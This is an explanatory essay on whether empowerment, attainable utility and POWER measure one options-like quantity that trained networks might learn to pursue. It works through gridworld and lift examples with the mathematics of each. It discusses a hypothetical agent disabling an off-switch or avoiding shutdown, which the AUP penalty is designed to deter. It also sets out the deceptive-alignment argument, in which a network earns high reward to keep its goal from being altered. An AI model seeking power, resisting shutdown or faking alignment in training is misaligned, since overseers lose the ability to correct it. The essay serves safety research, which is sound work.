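# Do empowerment, attainable utility and average-over-rewards power measure one thing that trained networks could learn?

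## What is claimed, and the concepts it rests on

Suppose a robot in an office building may be given any of a hundred errands, such as fetching a parcel, watering the plants or carrying a note to the third floor. It will do better on most of them if its battery is full and the doors along its way are unlocked. These conditions are worth having, though neither is itself an errand, because they increase the number of possible errands the robot can complete.

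Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers in the field have tried to quantify this everyday notion of having options with three main families of measures. Empowerment is how much the actions of an agent (the system choosing them) can influence what it later observes, measured in bits. Attainable utility is the best score the agent could still achieve on one particular goal. POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the ordinary word, is the average of such best scores over many possible goals. The measures matter for AI safety because options include money, access and staying switched on, and a system that sought these for their own sake would be hard to control.

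An argument about trained neural networks builds on the measures. It consists of three claims:

1. The formal measures of options identify one quantity.
2. Most task rewards favour states in which that quantity is high.
3. A network trained on many such rewards therefore learns to pursue the quantity.

Each of these claims could be false while the others are true. The measures might rank situations differently, even if most rewards favour options in some sense and networks learn to seek options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reports that empowerment and a measure of goal attainment were correlated but far from interchangeable in simulated environments.

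Or the measures might agree on a state that most rewards give no reason to visit. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example, which can be adapted to the office building. One route takes the robot to a junction from which it can reach three rooms, and a more direct route takes it to a corridor that serves only two of the three. Suppose the reward in each room is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of three such numbers is 3/4 on average and the best of two is 2/3, so the junction has more POWER. But for two-thirds of rewards, the best room is one of the two on the corridor, so going to the junction is a detour.

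Finally, even if the measures agree and most rewards favour keeping options open, the trained robot might have learned only a hundred routines, some of which include a stop at the charger. The theorems about POWER concern optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

### States, policies and optimal value

The reward-based measures share a model, the Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, how much charge it has and which doors are locked. An *action* is a move available in that state. The probability of each possible next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state (or to each state and action), and each errand has its own reward function.

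Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away is worth practically nothing, but at γ = 0.996, a setting from the experiments on attainable utility, it keeps about two thirds of its value. The choice of γ matters a good deal for options, because most of them yield their rewards late.

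The *optimal value* of a state, for a given reward function, is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot might receive a reward of 1, once, for reaching the parcel room. If the door is unlocked, the room is two steps away and the optimal value is 0.9² = 0.81. If the door is locked, the robot must first fetch a key, so the trip takes six steps and the value drops to 0.53. If a second reward function instead rewards watering the plants one step down the hall, its optimal value is 0.9 whether or not that door is locked. A flat battery reduces both values to zero. The optimal values for two reward functions may therefore depend on the same feature of the world or on different ones, and the claim about most rewards concerns how often they depend on the same ones.

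Attainable utility is another name for optimal value, and the term stresses what the agent could achieve if it adopted a given goal. Claims about most rewards, or about an average over rewards, require a *reward distribution*, which gives the probability of each reward function. The choice of distribution affects which states have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution gives reward only in a dead-end state, that state has the greatest POWER. They also note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so a result about arbitrary rewards may not carry over to the rewards people train on.

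### Control in bits

Empowerment comes from information theory, and the calculation contains no reward function. Its starting point is *entropy*, the uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once one knows X. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two, that is, how much X tells one about Y:

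I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose the robot is in a lift with two buttons. Button A always takes it to floor A. Button B is faulty, and takes it to floor B half the time and to floor A the other half. If the robot presses each button equally often, it arrives at floor A with probability 3/4 and at floor B with probability 1/4, so the entropy of the floor is 0.81 bits. Knowing that it pressed A leaves no uncertainty about the floor, and knowing that it pressed B leaves 1 bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The mutual information between button and floor is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. It would be 1 bit in a working lift and 0 in a lift that never moves.

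That number depends on how often the robot presses each button. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all possible frequencies. For the faulty lift, the maximum is about 0.32 bits, which the robot reaches by pressing B 40 percent of the time. If the robot only ever presses A, the mutual information is zero, but the lift's capacity is still about 0.32 bits.

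In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) define the measure as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. They also stress that it describes the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the agent can bring about and tell apart. If the robot can bring about eight such situations, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether they are rooms full of parcels or identical cupboards with different numbers on their doors. A measure built from rewards can value the rooms and the cupboards very differently, so the measures won't necessarily agree.

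### Where the argument comes from

The idea that different rewards favour the same states grew out of a practical problem. Designers often specify a reward wrongly and correct it after they see the result, but by then the agent may have done lasting damage. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that spills paint or breaks a machine. The paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and the broken machine interferes with making every product that needs it. The objective the designers meant is probably among those affected, although nobody has written it down.

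Their remedy, attainable utility preservation (AUP), subtracts a penalty from the task reward. The penalty is how much an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's attainable utility for a set of auxiliary rewards. Surprisingly, random auxiliary rewards worked. In one small gridworld, the agent could reach its goal quickly by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, and five random rewards were enough to make it go around. Turner and colleagues had asked whether optimal values are correlated across a wide range of reward functions, and they took this result as support. Without such a correlation, they argued, they would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembles an instruction to avoid side effects.

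This supports somewhat less than it seems to. AUP penalises change in either direction, so the five rewards could have deterred the agent from shoving the crate even if doing so raised attainable utility for some of them and lowered it for others. Several rewards can be affected by the same event even if different states are good for each. A variant that penalised only losses also left the crate alone, which supports the stronger reading that the same states are good for different rewards. But that variant used thirty auxiliary rewards, and the test used only one small grid.

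A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made the conjecture explicit in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent earns reward for building or removing patterns of cells and can destroy other patterns along the way. A single auxiliary reward was enough. With default settings in one task, the AUP agent collected 98 percent of the reward and caused just over half the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. To explain this, Turner and colleagues wrote that they suspect optimal value at a state is "heavily correlated across reward functions".

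It is a guess made after the fact, and they present it as one. Two other results in the same experiments fit it poorly. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, but if optimal values were correlated, the extra rewards should have been redundant at worst. The auxiliary reward that worked best was the output of an encoder, a network that had learned to compress the game screen into a single number. A random projection of the screen, which is closer to an arbitrary reward, did well on one task and only slightly reduced side effects on the other three. Poor estimates may explain both results, since the agents had to learn the auxiliary values and so didn't have the true optimal ones. The paper on POWER also calls the correlation a speculation. It proves instead that in environments with certain symmetries, one action is optimal for more rewards than another.

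The claim about what a network comes to want has a separate source, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). This position paper considers a large network that developers first train to predict data and then train with human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks. Its main heuristic is that, all else equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them, roughly as evolution gave humans a goal of winning social approval because approval went along with reproductive success. In their view, the correlation need not be perfect, since a network could learn the goal with some narrow exceptions.

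Ngo and colleagues classify the example as a spurious correlation, and they expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of these. If anything, this helps the argument, because variety should remove whatever is peculiar to a few tasks (the parcel room happens to be painted green) and leave whatever nearly all tasks have in common. But they give resources only two sentences, hedge the claim with "could", and offer no experiment to support it.

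The same paper also makes a much stronger claim, that "Goals which motivate power-seeking would be reinforced during training". This claim rests on deceptive alignment, not on the argument about shared rewards. Suppose a network already has some far-reaching goal and can work out that it is in training. High reward makes developers more likely to trust and deploy it, and makes training less likely to alter its goal. So the network earns high reward for the sake of its goal, and training reinforces that goal. This would work for almost any far-reaching goal, even if the hundred errands had nothing in common, so evidence for deceptive alignment is not evidence that networks learn a quantity which many rewards share.

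### Computing a quantity, rewarding it, pursuing it

An engineer with a floor plan can compute the office robot's empowerment at every spot in the building. The values don't depend on the robot's program, which might ignore doors, and training doesn't change them. So even if a measure rises along a trained agent's path, that alone doesn't show why the agent took it.

Training may reward a quantity directly or indirectly. AUP does so directly, because its reward includes a term for attainable utility. In the errand case, the reward covers only parcels and plants, so training rewards charging indirectly, through the deliveries it makes possible later. How much training rewards charging depends on the errands. If none of them needs more than one battery charge, training doesn't reward charging at all.

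A network *represents* a quantity, such as the number of open rooms, if a researcher could read it off some part of the network's internal activity that tracks it. The network *pursues* the quantity if it selects actions for their effect on that quantity. To plan a route, a robot needs to represent which doors are open, but it may have no tendency to open them. Ngo and colleagues say a network has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They add that, on a strict reading of "consistently", the network must keep pursuing the goal even when it is no longer a means to something else.

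Salge and colleagues draw a similar distinction for living things, between behaving as if maximising empowerment and actually computing it. Most people would say that it is better to own a corkscrew than not, without working through all the futures in which they might need one. Because evolution gives sparse feedback, it may have equipped organisms with a simple, general-purpose stand-in for "this will be useful", and they would then behave as if they were maximising empowerment. Salge and colleagues regard even this hypothesis as unproven, and they do not propose the stronger one, that organisms compute empowerment. A trained network with limited capacity might also do better with one stand-in than with many separate calculations, but this is only an analogy.

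In at least one toy case, an agent came to pursue something that had been a means to reward. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When the experimenters reversed the proportion, the agent kept competently collecting keys, although most no longer had a box to open. Its behaviour in training was equally consistent with pursuing boxes and pursuing keys, and only the surplus of keys distinguished the two. However, the agent could see keys on its screen, whereas the number of goals still within reach is a property of the whole environment that a network would have to estimate before it could pursue it.

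## How the three measures are defined, computed on one small example

The three families of measures define "how many goals are within reach" differently, and an example with only a few states is enough to show how.

Turner and colleagues use such an environment as the running example in their paper on POWER. From a fork, the agent can enter a terminal state, which it never leaves, or turn left or right. The left branch leads to two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1 at the next step. In the office building, L2 would be a loading bay where the robot may stop but not park. The right branch leads to R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The environment is deterministic.

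On the right, the agent has an equivalent for everything it can do on the left, and it can also settle in the other state. So we would expect a measure of options to rank R1 above L1, and L1 above the terminal state.

### Empowerment on the fork

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment in 2005. In their version the agent makes n moves and then reads its sensor once. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the most that the moves can tell about that reading:

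Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Yₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the moves, Yₙ is the reading after the last move, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the sequences of moves that start from s. These probabilities are used only to score the state.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of moves has exactly one result, so H(Y|A) is zero. Empowerment is therefore the maximum of H(Y), which is the logarithm of the number of reachable readings. Klyubin and colleagues' first example is an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stand still. Its 3,125 possible five-move sequences lead to only 61 different cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits.

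The maximisation is needed because the simpler assumption, that the agent picks every action equally often, can understate how much the agent controls. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. The agent can choose between two outcomes, but if it picks actions uniformly, it lands in state 1 almost every time, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The maximisation gives the odd action half of the probability, so the capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

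Longer horizons make the problem worse. In another of their examples, the agent has two actions with distinct results, but most longer action sequences end in a state the agent cannot leave. The effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps under uniform choice, but stays at 2 under the maximising choice because the agent can still bring about either of two results.

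On the fork, empowerment can be computed by counting the states the agent can reach. From the terminal state it can reach only one, so its empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. After any number of steps from L1 it can be at L1 or L2, and from R1 it can be at R1 or R2. L1 and R1 therefore both have an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, whatever the horizon.

This is because this version measures only where the agent can be at one chosen moment. The agent can be at L2 at step 10 and at step 20, but not at every step in between, and a single measurement at the end misses that. Turner and colleagues make the same criticism using two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate and a later state independently. They suggest that looking at whole trajectories could fix the problem.

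### Feedback and whole paths

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment on whole trajectories. They drop another restriction of the original version, that the agent must choose all its moves in advance. Information theorists call that restricted setup an open loop, and they call it a closed loop when later moves can depend on earlier sensor readings.

The difference can be large when chance is involved. Suppose a lift first stops at floor A or floor B at random, and the robot can then press "stay" or "switch". If the robot has to decide beforehand, it ends up on either floor with probability 1/2 whatever it presses, so it has 0 bits of control. If it can look first, it can choose the floor every time, so it has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues nevertheless expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, and most of the work they surveyed used open loops, which are far easier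 to compute.

Feedback also means that ordinary mutual information no longer measures control. If a lamp comes on red or green at random, and the robot then raises a flag of the same colour, flag and lamp share 1 bit of information, although the robot has no influence on the lamp. *Directed information* removes this error. It goes through the steps in order:

I(A → Y) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

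Each term measures only the information about the new reading that the actions so far add to the earlier readings. The lamp's colour is known from the first reading, so the flag adds nothing and the sum is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) takes directed information as the right starting point for defining empowerment, because it covers agents with and without feedback.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version is the largest directed information that any way of acting can produce between the agent's actions and the whole sequence of states. It is never smaller than the open-loop version or the version that uses only the final state. In a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, so it does separate L1 from R1. Over two steps, an agent at L1 can stay twice, stay and then visit L2, or visit L2 and return. These three paths give log₂ 3 ≈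 1.58 bits. An agent at R1 can choose freely at both steps, so it has four paths, which give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Over three steps there are five paths from L1 and eight from R1, and the gap keeps growing with more steps.

Because the fork is deterministic, feedback plays no part in this result, and the gap comes entirely from counting paths instead of endpoints.

### POWER and its normalisation

POWER, unlike either version of empowerment, starts from rewards:

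POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_r(s) − r(s)]

E is the average over reward functions r from the chosen distribution, V_r(s) is the optimal value of s for r, and r(s) is the reward of s itself. Turner and colleagues subtract r(s) because the agent is already in s and receives that reward whatever it does. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, therefore turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

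Without the factor, the numbers would mostly reflect how patient the agent is. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average optimal value of the terminal state is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.999, though the agent has no control in either case. Its POWER is 1/2 at every γ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too, and it cannot exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over reward functions. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and can stay in every state.

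Under the same uniform rewards, an agent at R1 moves to whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward and stays there, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3, like the corridor with two rooms. An agent at L1 can stay in the better state only if that state is L1. If L2 is better, the best it can do is alternate between L1 and L2. When γ is close to 1, the agent therefore receives the larger of the two rewards on half of its steps, which averages 2/3, and the reward of L1 on the other half, which averages 1/2. This gives L1 a POWER of 7/12, just under 0.6. For other discount rates, Turner and colleagues give the formula (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

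| State | Empowerment, final state only | Empowerment, two-step path | POWER, γ near 1 | POWER, γ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L1 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| R1 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The POWER columns follow from Turner and colleagues' formulas. The empowerment columns are simple counts that do not appear in their paper.

When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the agent has two options for that step from either L1 or R1. POWER therefore ties the two states, as the original version of empowerment does. In this environment, the measures disagree because they handle time differently. POWER with a patient agent and empowerment over whole paths both put the three states in the expected order. When each covers only a single moment, neither distinguishes stopping at L2 from staying there. But this agreement holds only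 because every state's reward has the same uniform distribution. If the reward of L2 ranged from 0 to 10 while the others still ranged from 0 to 1, the POWER of L1 would rise to about 2.8 for γ near 1, well above R1, and no version of empowerment would change.

The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. For such cases they define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward. Their example has five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the variant gives 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find only the three easy states, and 5/6 for one that can find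 all five. For a trained network, this variant is arguably more relevant, since options the network has never learned to use can't have affected the reward it received in training.

### Attainable utility and the AUP penalty

POWER merges many optimal values into one average, whereas the AUP penalty counts the change in each one separately. Its formula uses *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action, for a given reward, is the best discounted score the agent can still get if it takes that action now and pursues that reward optimally afterwards. For auxiliary rewards numbered i, Turner and colleagues define the penalty in *Conservative Agency* as

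Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The agent then receives its task reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale. In the main version, Scale is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose, for example, that reaching a goal pays 1 and ends the episode. All auxiliary Q-values then fall to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching its goal. With λ above 1 it would never finish the task.

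The AUP penalty differs from a change in average attainable utility because it adds up the sizes of gains and losses instead of letting them cancel. Neither paper makes this comparison, but the fork can illustrate it with three auxiliary rewards, which give 1 per step in the terminal state, R1 and R2 respectively. With the same normalisation as POWER, the attainable utilities are (1, 0, 0) at the terminal state and (0, 1, 1) at R1. The average is 1/3 at the terminal state and 2/3 at R1, a difference of 1/3. The individual changes from the terminal state to R1 are −1, +1 and +1, so the mean absolute change is 1, three times as large. Without the reward for R2, the average is 1/2 at both states, but the mean absolute change is still 1.

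AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what its designers want. Turner and colleagues count gains in order to penalize avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent at the fork will drift into the terminal state (that is, someone will switch it off) unless it turns right. Turning right raises its attainable utility for the rewards in R1 and R2. A penalty on losses alone would count only the drop in attainable utility for the reward in the terminal state, and would be zero if the auxiliary rewards didn't include that one. With absolute changes, avoiding shutdown gets a large penalty. So an agent with a low AUP penalty leaves its options, many or few, roughly as they would have been.

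This makes the measure depend on the choice of default, or *baseline*. With three auxiliary rewards and γ near 1, the absolute changes in utility sum to 3 whether the agent turns right or steps into the terminal state. Scaling divides this by the sum of the default's utilities. If the default is the terminal state, that sum is 1, so turning right has a penalty of 3. If the default is to drift right, the sum is 2, so stepping into the terminal state has a penalty of 3/2. POWER has no default, and the difference between two states is the same size in both directions.

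Turner and colleagues consider three baselines. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes that happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal has a reason to destroy it after collecting the reward, because the vase would be gone without the robot. They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, but this can understate delayed effects. In one of their examples, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. By their calculation, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because an agent that idles for one step can still disable it at the next. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. To address this, they use a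 model to simulate several further steps of inaction before comparing.

### What the researcher has to choose

All three measures depend on choices beyond the robot and the floor plan. For empowerment, one such choice is the horizon. From L2 the agent can only go to L1, so its one-step empowerment is 0 bits, as in the terminal state, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment keeps changing between even and odd horizons, so it has no long-run value. They also object in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment depends on how actions are encoded. Duplicate actions don't change it, as the example with 100 actions shows, but if every pair of moves is treated as a single action, the same horizon n covers twice as many moves.

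The discount rate γ plays a similar role in POWER and in attainable utility. POWER has a limit as γ approaches 1, but that limit doesn't reflect any loss of options that the agent can undo in one step. If the agent can move between two states with certainty in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. The gap between L1 and L2, for example, is 1/6 when γ is near 0, less than 0.01 at γ = 0.9, and zero in the limit. One-step empowerment, by contrast, mostly reflects losses that can be undone in one step.

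Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensor detects. Klyubin and colleagues put a box that the agent can push on their endless grid. If the sensor detects where the box is, five-step empowerment rises near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. If the world and actions stay the same but the sensor detects only the agent's own position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. A box that can't be moved lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it gets in the agent's way.

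Recent papers include such choices in the definition. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) uses a general form in which one specifies separate time windows for the actions and the observations. Continuous environments also require a decision about noise. Jung and colleagues note that if positions are exact real numbers, practically every action has a slightly different result, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. They add a little artificial noise, which in effect sets how small a difference still counts.

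POWER needs a reward distribution but no sensor or noise, and AUP needs a set of auxiliary rewards. Economists faced a similar choice when they asked how to rank menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must rank menus by counting the options, a principle they call naive. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who finds a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Such a person can be understood as uncertain about her future tastes, and as valuing a menu by how good its best item will be on average. Empowerment in a deterministic world is a form of counting, while POWER has Kreps's form, with reward functions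 in place of tastes. The two approaches can coincide. *Notes on Effective Freedom* derives either counting or a ranking by the best item alone, depending on which collection of preferences one allows. Likewise, an agent that can settle in any of n states with independent uniform rewards has a POWER of n/(n + 1) as γ approaches 1, which depends only on the count. But POWER differs from the economists' models in where the tastes come from. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend Kreps's model so that a person's preferences among menus determine her possible future tastes almost uniquely, whereas the researcher has to supply the reward distribution for POWER.

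## Proofs and calculations on whether the measures agree

On the fork, POWER and empowerment ranked the states the same way when both covered a long period and every state had the same reward distribution. The fork has only a handful of states, so the agreement could be an accident, and larger examples and general proofs are a better test.

### Empowerment and distance in a maze

The oldest comparison comes from the paper that introduced empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues computed an agent's empowerment in every cell of a 10-by-10 maze with walls between some of the cells. They compared it with the average shortest-path length from each cell to the others, a natural measure of how easily the agent can reach the rest of the maze.

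The agent knows its position and nothing happens by chance, so n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within n steps. One-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits (2 to 5 cells), and ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits (roughly 23 to 85 cells). Cells with a short average distance to the rest tended to have high ten-step empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues call the two quantities "roughly anti-correlated" and plot them, but they give no correlation coefficient.

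Attainable utility is closely related to distance. Suppose each cell has its own reward function, which gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches that cell. If the cell is d steps away, the attainable utility for its reward function is γ^d. For γ close to 1, this is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)d, so the average over all cells falls approximately linearly as the average distance rises. Empowerment and average attainable utility therefore summarize the same distances, but empowerment only counts those up to n, while the average includes them all.

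The two can therefore disagree when much of the environment lies beyond the horizon. Suppose three corridors connect a junction to three large halls, each ten steps away. A robot at the junction can reach 16 cells within five steps, so its five-step empowerment is 4 bits. In the middle of a hall it may be able to reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. But the junction is closer to everything on average, because a robot in one hall must cross twenty steps of corridor to reach either of the others.

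Lengthening the horizon can stop empowerment from ranking the cells at all. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps, the agent in the maze could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 everywhere. They also report that Anthony and colleagues (2008) found a link between empowerment and closeness to other states in two further kinds of environment, a grid with a pushable box and randomly generated networks. In the grid, the link did not hold where the agent could not reach the box within its horizon. As of Salge and colleagues' 2013 survey, nobody had characterised even part of the class of environments in which the link holds.

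Klyubin and colleagues name another exception, a maze with a predator. Average distance isn't affected by the predator, but empowerment is if one assumes that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect. Attainable utility would also reflect the predator, because a dead agent can't collect rewards. The exception therefore counts against using distance as a substitute for attainable utility, but doesn't show that the two families of measures disagree.

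### Individual power as an average over rewards

To compare the families when actions can fail, it helps to have a measure that is built from goals but expressed in bits. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose one, now called *individual power*. They want AI systems to protect and increase people's power, and they define a person's power by the goals the person could attain:

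I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over a family of possible goals g. C(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain g from state s if they pursued it. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has an individual power of log₂ k bits, the same form that empowerment takes in a deterministic world.

The exponent ζ sets how much unreliability counts against a goal. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in total. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit, because four goals at probability 1/2 add up to 2, as do two certain goals. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham choose an exponent above 1 because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty.

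With ζ = 1, individual power is an average over rewards in a different form. The following derivation is not in their paper, but it takes only a few steps. Assume that there is no discounting and that the agent pursues each goal optimally. Give each of the N goals a reward function that pays 1 once, when the agent attains it. The expected reward of a policy is then its probability of attaining the goal, so the optimal value V(g) equals C(s, g). Therefore

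I(s) = log₂ Σ V(g) = log₂(N × average V)

Since N is fixed, ranking states by individual power is the same as ranking them by average attainable utility over these N rewards.

If the agent can stay wherever it attains a goal, the average is also POWER. Suppose each reward function gives a reward of 1 per step in its own goal state, and the reward distribution picks one of the N functions at random. For an agent that has not yet reached a goal, the normalised value approaches the probability of reaching it as γ approaches 1. Individual power is then log₂(N × POWER).

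This exact link does not always hold. If a goal is a place the agent must leave at once, such as the loading bay L2, individual power counts a single visit as full success, whereas a patient agent's POWER counts only the half of its steps that it could spend there. The link also fails if the exponent is above 1. If the agent pursues its goals less than optimally, as Heitzig and Potham assume people do, individual power corresponds to the variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows.

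### A chain from attained goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove inequalities relating individual power to empowerment. Their paper, a preprint dated 4 November 2026, is about a human whom a robot assists. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the robot is part of the human's environment, so the inequalities apply to any single agent. The researchers disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code under one author's direction. They used other language models to look for errors, and they take full responsibility for the result. The proof combines standard inequalities in a few short steps, and a reader can check the small examples by hand.

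*Goal revelation* links the two measures. It is the mutual information between the agent's goal G and the path of states ξ that follows, for an observer who knows the family of goals and considers each equally likely. With four goals, its maximum is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, reached when the path always identifies the goal. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal.

The main theorem is a chain of three inequalities:

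B(s) ≤ I(G ; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E(s)

B is a lower bound computed from individual power, I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the agent's actual actions to the path, and E is empowerment over whole paths with feedback.

The floor comes from a guessing game. The observer watches the path and guesses whichever goal it satisfies. If no path can satisfy two goals, the guess is right at least as often as the agent attains its goal. On average over N goals this is at least 2^I/N, so the chance e of a wrong guess is at most 1 − 2^I/N. *Fano's inequality* limits how much uncertainty about the goal can remain when a guess is usually right. One first asks whether the guess was correct, which takes h(e) bits (the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e). If it was wrong, one asks which of the other N − 1 goals it was. This gives

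B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where e is set to its upper limit, 1 − 2^I/N. If that limit is no better than random guessing, the floor is zero. With four goals that the agent attains 90 percent of the time each, the floor is 1.37 of a possible 2 bits.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the actions, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than the actions put into it. The agent may react to earlier states, as the robot with the flag reacted to the lamp, so ordinary mutual information doesn't work for this step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use a result that Massey proved for directed information in 1990. The two quantities differ by whatever randomness in the actions reaches the path without depending on the goal. They are equal for an agent that follows a fixed policy for each goal, because its actions have no such randomness.

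The last inequality is the easiest to prove, because empowerment is the maximum of directed information over all ways of acting, including the agent's actual behaviour.

Heitzig and Potham prove that empowerment is at most individual power for an agent that acts only once, if the goals are exactly the possible outcomes, the exponent is 1 and pursuit is optimal. Each outcome has a highest probability that any action can give it, and these probabilities add up to 2^I, where I is individual power. Dividing each by that sum gives a reference distribution, and no action makes any outcome more than 2^I times as likely as it is under that distribution. Knowing the action therefore gives at most I bits of information about the outcome. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture a similar bound over many steps, for a suitable choice of goals.

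So in the one-step case, individual power sets an upper and a lower bound on empowerment. These bounds can be far apart. With five goals and an individual power of 1.23 bits, they allow any empowerment between about 0.26 and 1.23 bits. This leaves room for the two measures to rank a pair of states in opposite orders, which can be illustrated by comparing the lift whose button B works only half the time with a second lift. In the second lift, each button takes the robot to the intended floor 80 percent of the time and to the other floor otherwise. The robot is equally likely to want either floor.

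| Measure | One faulty button | Both buttons 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of reaching the wanted floor | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 0.58 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Floor on goal revelation | 0.19 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Goal revelation and directed information | 0.31 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.32 bits | 0.28 bits |

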